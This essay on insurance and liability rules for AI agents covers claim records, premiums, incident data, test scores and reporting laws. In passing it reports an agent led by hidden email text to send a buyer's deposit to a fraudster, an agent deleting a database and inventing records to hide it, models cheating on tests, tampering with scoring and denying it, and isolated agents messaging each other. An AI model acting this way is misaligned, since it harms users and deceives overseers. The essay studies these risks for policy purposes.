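**A pay-first rule would weaken deterrence.** *Acting with AI* (2026), which proposes liability rules for AI agents, argues that insurance settles who pays but not who is responsible or why. It warns of moral hazard unless liability also depends on whether an agent had proper safeguards. The suits against OpenAI lend some support to this concern. Carrier Management reports that after the Raine family sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive alerts about signs of distress. OpenAI might have felt less pressure to add these controls if an insurer had quietly paid the family.

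But a pay-first rule doesn't have to end lawsuits. The British Act leaves victims free to sue anyone responsible, although few have much reason to once they have been compensated. An AI law could preserve that right and require insurers to publish anonymised accounts of the deaths for which they paid compensation. This would cost more than barring injury claims, as New Zealand does, and would conflict with insurers' preference for a known limit on what one accident can cost.

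Compulsory insurance is likely to improve safety more when an AI product harms third parties than when it harms its own customers. Trout finds less room for insurers to reduce harm to customers, because customers can already switch to a safer product. For example, parents may stop their children from using a chatbot after a well-publicised death. People who lose power in a blackout caused by AI cannot protect themselves by choosing a different provider.

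**A pay-first rule would bring many claims.** AI systems constantly make small mistakes, and a payer that didn't ask about fault would attract many people with minor complaints. If a service had 500 million users and one in 1,000 made a claim each year, there would be 500,000 claims. Investigating them at $1,000 each would cost $500 million, as much as the expected loss from the catastrophe.

A scheme could avoid most of this by covering only deaths, serious injuries and losses above a set amount, such as $10,000. Ordinary consumer law would deal with minor errors, such as a chatbot giving someone the wrong opening hours. The cut-off would be unfair to someone who lost $9,000, but without one, small claims could take money from people with serious injuries. Fraud might be harder to control, since a claimant could coax a chatbot into giving bad advice and then pretend to have followed it.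 The payer would need the whole conversation and evidence that the loss was real.

A pay-first rule also raises a fairness problem, because a patient hurt by an AI system's advice would be paid without proof of fault, while one hurt by the same advice from a doctor would have to prove negligence. British law already accepts a similar difference between people hit by self-driving cars and those hit by human drivers. This difference is easier to defend where AI makes fault unusually hard to prove than where a doctor read the AI's advice and chose to follow it.

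**Money cannot repair some harms.** Compensation pays for care and lost income, but it can't bring back a child who has died, and nobody would be left to receive it after human extinction. Interface also points to harms that are hard to value or that appear only across a whole society, such as violations of rights and the spread of misinformation. A pay-first insurer would not know whom to pay for a gradual loss of trust in the news.

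These harms are a reason to limit what the scheme covers and regulate the rest, but they would not justify leaving an injured person unpaid. The greater danger is that governments might treat an insurance certificate as proof that a model was safe enough to release. Britain avoids this for self-driving cars by requiring official approval as well as insurance. Without a similar check on frontier AI, a developer could release a model by paying the premium, even if no insurer would have to pay for the model's worst effects.

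## The data a frontier AI scheme would have to gather

An insurer that pays first for harm from AI needs data to decide claims, recover what it has paid, set premiums, and estimate how much a single fault could cost it. Several companies hold the relevant records, and few of them have to share any with an insurer.

| Use | Records needed | Who holds them | What exists now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding a claim | What the agent did, on whose instructions and with what permissions | Deployer, software supplier and model developer | Logs that vary from firm to firm |
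| Recovering the money | Evidence of why the agent did it, including a working copy of the model | Mostly the developer | Little that an outsider can demand |
| Setting a premium | Amount of use, failure rates and the cost of past losses | Developers know the use, insurers know the cost of claims | Public incident lists and test scores |
| Estimating correlated loss | The models, cloud services and tools each customer depends on | Many separate suppliers | No systematic tracking |

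### Deciding a claim

A self-driving car's timestamps can show whether a person or the software was driving. An agent's record has to show more, because a person may instruct the agent, approve one step and leave it to do the rest. Trout and colleagues want businesses to log model versions, data sources and tool calls (the commands through which an agent uses other software). The illustrative minimum record below adapts their suggestions to a single claim.

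| Field | What it contains | Why the insurer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version of the model and of the software around it | A fault may exist in only one version |
| Time | When the task and each action started and ended | To match the actions to the loss |
| Instructions | The user's request, the deployer's standing instructions and any outside text the agent read | To see whether the agent disobeyed or somebody misled it |
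| Permissions | The accounts, files and spending limits open to the agent | To see who gave it the power to do harm |
| Actions taken | Each tool call and its result | To link the agent to the loss |
| Human approvals | Who approved which step, and what they saw | To divide responsibility |
| Safeguards active | Which filters and limits were on | To check policy conditions and prepare a recovery claim |

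Suppose a law firm's agent pays deposits for people buying houses, and one morning it sends a buyer's $60,000 to a fraudster. The record shows the following:

- **09:02.** An employee tells the agent to pay the deposits due that day.
- **09:03.** The agent opens an email that seems to come from the seller's lawyer. It contains new bank details and hidden text telling the agent to skip its usual checks.
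- **09:04.** The agent changes the account number and sends the money.
- **Approvals.** None. A month earlier the firm had raised the amount that needs human approval from $10,000 to $100,000.
- **Safeguards.** The developer's filter for hidden instructions was on but raised no alert.

Under a deployer-first rule, the firm's insurer could pay the buyer based on the 09:04 entry. The other entries matter later, when the insurer tries to get its money back.

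The agent's own explanation is no substitute for this record. Replit's coding agent deleted a database and invented about 4,000 records to cover up the loss. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. The log therefore has to be stored where the agent cannot edit it.

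Outsiders harmed by an AI agent may not know whose agent it was. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. A small business might never have found out who was involved. To help with this, agents could attach an identifier to their actions, like a number plate, though criminals would remove it.

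The minimum record takes little storage. If each action took up two kilobytes, an agent that took a million actions a year would produce about 6.5 gigabytes over the 39-month retention period that Britain is considering for self-driving cars. Saving records only after a known incident would be risky because, as Trout and colleagues point out, a failing agent often appears to work normally while it produces plausible but wrong results. For example, a bookkeeping agent could misfile invoices for a year before an auditor found out.

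Privacy is a harder problem than storage. The instructions field might contain a client's medical history or a teenager's conversations about suicide. A company could encrypt that text and let the insurer read it only for a specific claim. Letting users delete their conversations would protect their privacy but could destroy the evidence for someone else's claim. Suzanne Adams's family, for example, would need to see what her son had discussed with ChatGPT.

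Developers will also want to protect trade secrets, such as the standing instructions they give a model and the reasoning text it generates. A neutral examiner could read this material and report only what is relevant to the claim.

### Recovering the money

To recover the $60,000 from the developer, the insurer has to show why the agent followed the hidden text. The developer will probably blame the law firm for removing human approval. Trout and colleagues suggest rerunning the same prompts on the underlying model without the deployer's software. If the model alone follows the hidden text in 900 of 1,000 runs, the developer looks responsible. If it does so in only 10, while the law firm's version does so in 900, the fault is more likely in the firm's set-up.

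This test requires a working copy of the model. Developers retire old models, so by the time an insurer sues, nobody outside the developer may be able to run the model that failed. A retention rule for AI should therefore cover retired models as well as logs. It should also cover the outside text the agent read, because a web page with a hidden instruction may have changed or disappeared before the lawsuit.

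Investigators might one day examine a model's internal workings directly. Trout and colleagues do not expect this to be practical soon, because researchers disagree about how reliable the methods are and developers would have to give outsiders deep access. Few claims would justify the cost of a full investigation anyway. An insurer would probably not pay for one over a single $60,000 deposit, but it might if the same hidden text had fooled a hundred firms.

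### What could replace miles

Motor insurers can charge by the mile because a mile means much the same for every car. AI has no equally natural exposure base.

| Exposure base | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes | Developers already count them for billing | Some models use many times more tokens for a small gain in performance |
| Tasks | Closest to a car journey | Summarising a memo and paying a supplier both count as one task |
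| Users | Suits chatbots, which mostly affect the person using them | One user can run hundreds of agents |
| Revenue | Insurers already ask for it | Shows little about how much a firm relies on AI |

Suppose one firm's agent uses a billion tokens a year to summarise documents for staff, while another's uses 100 million tokens to make 200,000 payments. If premiums were based on tokens, the first firm would pay ten times as much, although the second firm's agent is far more likely to lose somebody's money.

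Counting high-impact actions, such as payments, changes to outside systems and running code, would avoid this mistake. Trout and colleagues list the frequency of such actions among the data that model developers and cloud companies could give insurers, along with the model version and whether the customer has switched off content filters. A scheme could charge per high-impact action for agents, per user for chatbots, and per token where nobody counts the actions.

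Trout separates how much a company does from how carefully it does it, and thinks insurers find care harder to assess. Even a perfect exposure base measures only the amount of activity, and insurers also need to know how often that activity goes wrong.

### Counting incidents against use

Trout and colleagues tried to build an AI equivalent of deaths per mile from public data for 2023 to 2025. Their incident index averages four series, each set to 1 in 2023:

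- generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on press reports;
- OpenAI's figures for complaints about content, its own moderation and its reports to an American child-protection centre;
- Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and reports to the same centre;
- lawsuits involving generative AI, of which they count 173 in the three years.

The usage index combines Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily messages to ChatGPT, tokens processed across the industry, and businesses' spending on access to models. Spending counts twice, to balance the consumer figures. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26:

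3.77 ÷ 19.26 ≈ 19.6%

Reported incidents per unit of use had therefore fallen by about 80%. Leaving out any one series gives a 2025 ratio between 11.2% and 30.9%. Trout and colleagues also left out every possible pair, and the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. In the other version, only the two companies' own figures remained in the incident index, and the ratio rose sharply, partly because most of their 2023 data are missing.

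These checks show that no single source produces the result, but they can't detect a bias that affects most of the sources. If the true incident rate had stayed the same, the share of incidents that reach the public record would have had to fall by about 80%, for example from one in 10 to one in 51. That is a large drop, but Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting has grown as AI failures have become less newsworthy. Businesses also have good reason to keep their failures quiet.

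The companies' figures include harm prevented as well as harm done, and they rise when a company gets better at detecting misuse. The only comparison within one company shows much less improvement. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the moderation figures per message fell by only about 12%.

An insurer could not use the index to set a premium even if it were accurate. It shows a trend but not an absolute rate, and it contains no dollar figures, so average losses could have risen tenfold without affecting it.

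### Test scores in place of claims

Because claims data are scarce and soon out of date, Trout and colleagues propose pricing partly from tests of the customer's current system. In performance evaluations, an agent attempts realistic tasks, and its failure rate gives a rough probability of failure. Red teams attack the system to find out how bad a failure could be.

Suppose a tester gives the payments agent 10,000 simulated payments and it sends five to the wrong account, a failure rate of 0.05%. If the firm's other checks miss 5% of such errors and each missed error costs $20,000, the expected loss on 200,000 real payments a year is:

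200,000 × 0.05% × 5% × $20,000 = $100,000

Five failures are a small sample, but running more simulations is much faster than waiting for accidents. About 2.2 million simulated payments would produce the 1,082 events that actuaries traditionally want. The result would still depend on how closely the simulation resembled real work, and the test doesn't provide the 5% or the $20,000.

Test scores can differ widely between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker and from Faisal.

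| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, but charging 80 times the premium would be a mistake, because cheating doesn't always cause a loss. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using, which could lead to a claim at a real company. Tampering with the test's scoring system also counts as cheating, but it causes no loss outside the test.

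The scores are also imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The ranking also depends on which danger is tested. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting instructions hidden in outside text, the kind that cost the house buyer her deposit. The law firm's insurer would care more about that test than about the cheating test.

Insurers have usually made smaller adjustments for safety. Trout and colleagues report differences of up to about 40% in nuclear premiums and discounts of up to 25% in cyber insurance. AI insurers could start with similar adjustments and widen them if customers with worse scores made more claims. They would also need to keep changing the tests, because a customer whose model learned to fool the scoring system would get an undeserved discount.

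### Estimating correlated loss

An insurer's customers may depend on the same cloud company even if they use different model developers, because three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents run on. Trout and colleagues want insurers to map these connections, along with the tools and data sources that agents use and the amount of traffic between agents. They say nobody tracks this information systematically.

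With such a map, an insurer can build a disaster scenario. Suppose it has 1,000 customers, 450 of which use developer A's model. A faulty update corrupts records for 12 hours, affecting 20% of those customers at an average cost of $300,000:

450 × 20% × $300,000 = $27 million

Now suppose another 150 customers named developer B on their application forms, but use a bookkeeping tool built on A's model. If the fault affects them at the same rate, the loss rises by a third, to $36 million. An insurer that asked only about each customer's main supplier would have missed the extra loss.

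A full set of scenarios would vary the cause, the duration and the way the damage spreads. Insurers would then estimate the loss they expect to exceed only once in 100 or 250 years, and hold capital or buy reinsurance to cover it. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have built such scenarios for cyberattacks, and a committee of British MPs has called for AI versions.

A map of suppliers would still miss some connections between AI agents. Faisal reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Trout and colleagues doubt that more than 50 people in the world work full time on studying failures among interacting agents.

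### What developers must report by law

Governments are beginning to collect data on serious AI incidents, but mainly for their own use. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the American states with laws on incident reporting by frontier developers.

| Law | Deadline for a report | Who receives it | What insurers can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual reports, due to begin by January 2027 |
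| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No special access |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Very little |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems once those rules apply | Normally 15 days | National authorities | Very little |

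Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* gives California's two deadlines for reporting incidents. A report must describe the incident, give its date and state whether it involved the use of a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It doesn't have to state the incident's cost. Officials can share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so insurers will have to rely on the annual summaries. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives the date the summaries begin.

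These summaries will probably contain few cases, because California's law concerns extreme events, such as injuries after a developer loses control of a model, or disasters with more than 50 serious casualties or $1 billion of damage. The buyer's lost deposit would not qualify, nor would most of the claims an insurer needs for everyday pricing.

*SB 53* also requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. An insurer covering catastrophes would want to read these summaries, but they are exempt from disclosure too. Members of the public can report incidents, so an insurer could presumably add to the state's records even though it could not read them.

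California's rules may change. On 18 November 2026 the state released its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). How California implements its law could affect AI policy well beyond its borders, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). One useful step would be to give licensed insurers the full reports under a duty of confidentiality. New York may find this easier, because the department that will receive its reports also regulates insurers.

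### A shared database and confidential near misses

Public collections are better at showing what goes wrong than how often it happens. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 complaints about AI agents from online posts. An AI classifier rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people rarely post about agents that work properly.

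Insurers could do better by pooling their claims data. Cyber insurers kept theirs to themselves for years, until several large ones formed a data-sharing company, CyberAcuView, in 2021. Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to start sooner, using a standard format that records the system, the type of harm, the causes and the estimated loss. They argue that AI data are less sensitive than cyber data, since the rate at which a model invents facts doesn't help hackers or identify anyone. The data also go out of date within months, so an insurer gains little by keeping them private. American competition law allows such pooling, and a pay-first law could require every payer to contribute its closed claims.

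Data on near misses is harder to collect because nobody files a claim for them. NASA runs a confidential system where pilots and others report aviation safety problems. Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymised equivalent for AI, but doubt that developers would use it to report near misses that could damage their reputations. They therefore also want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents.

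Reports will be hard to anonymize with so few frontier developers, because the details of an incident may be enough to identify the company. Legal protection might work better. A law could stop claimants from using a near-miss report as evidence in court, while leaving the underlying logs available to anyone the system had injured.

### Events that have never happened

No AI disaster has yet caused $100 billion of damage, so even complete records could not show how often one occurs. Chatbots built on large models have been in wide use for about four years. By the 3/*n* rule used for robotaxi deaths, that record rules out only rates above about three disasters every four years. Showing that the rate was below 0.5% a year would take 600 years without a disaster, with the models unchanged throughout.

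Near misses can narrow the range only if the insurer also assumes how often such events end in catastrophe. If developers reported 20 escapes from control in a year, a rate of one catastrophe per 100 escapes would mean one every five years on average, while a rate of one per 100,000 would mean one every 5,000 years.
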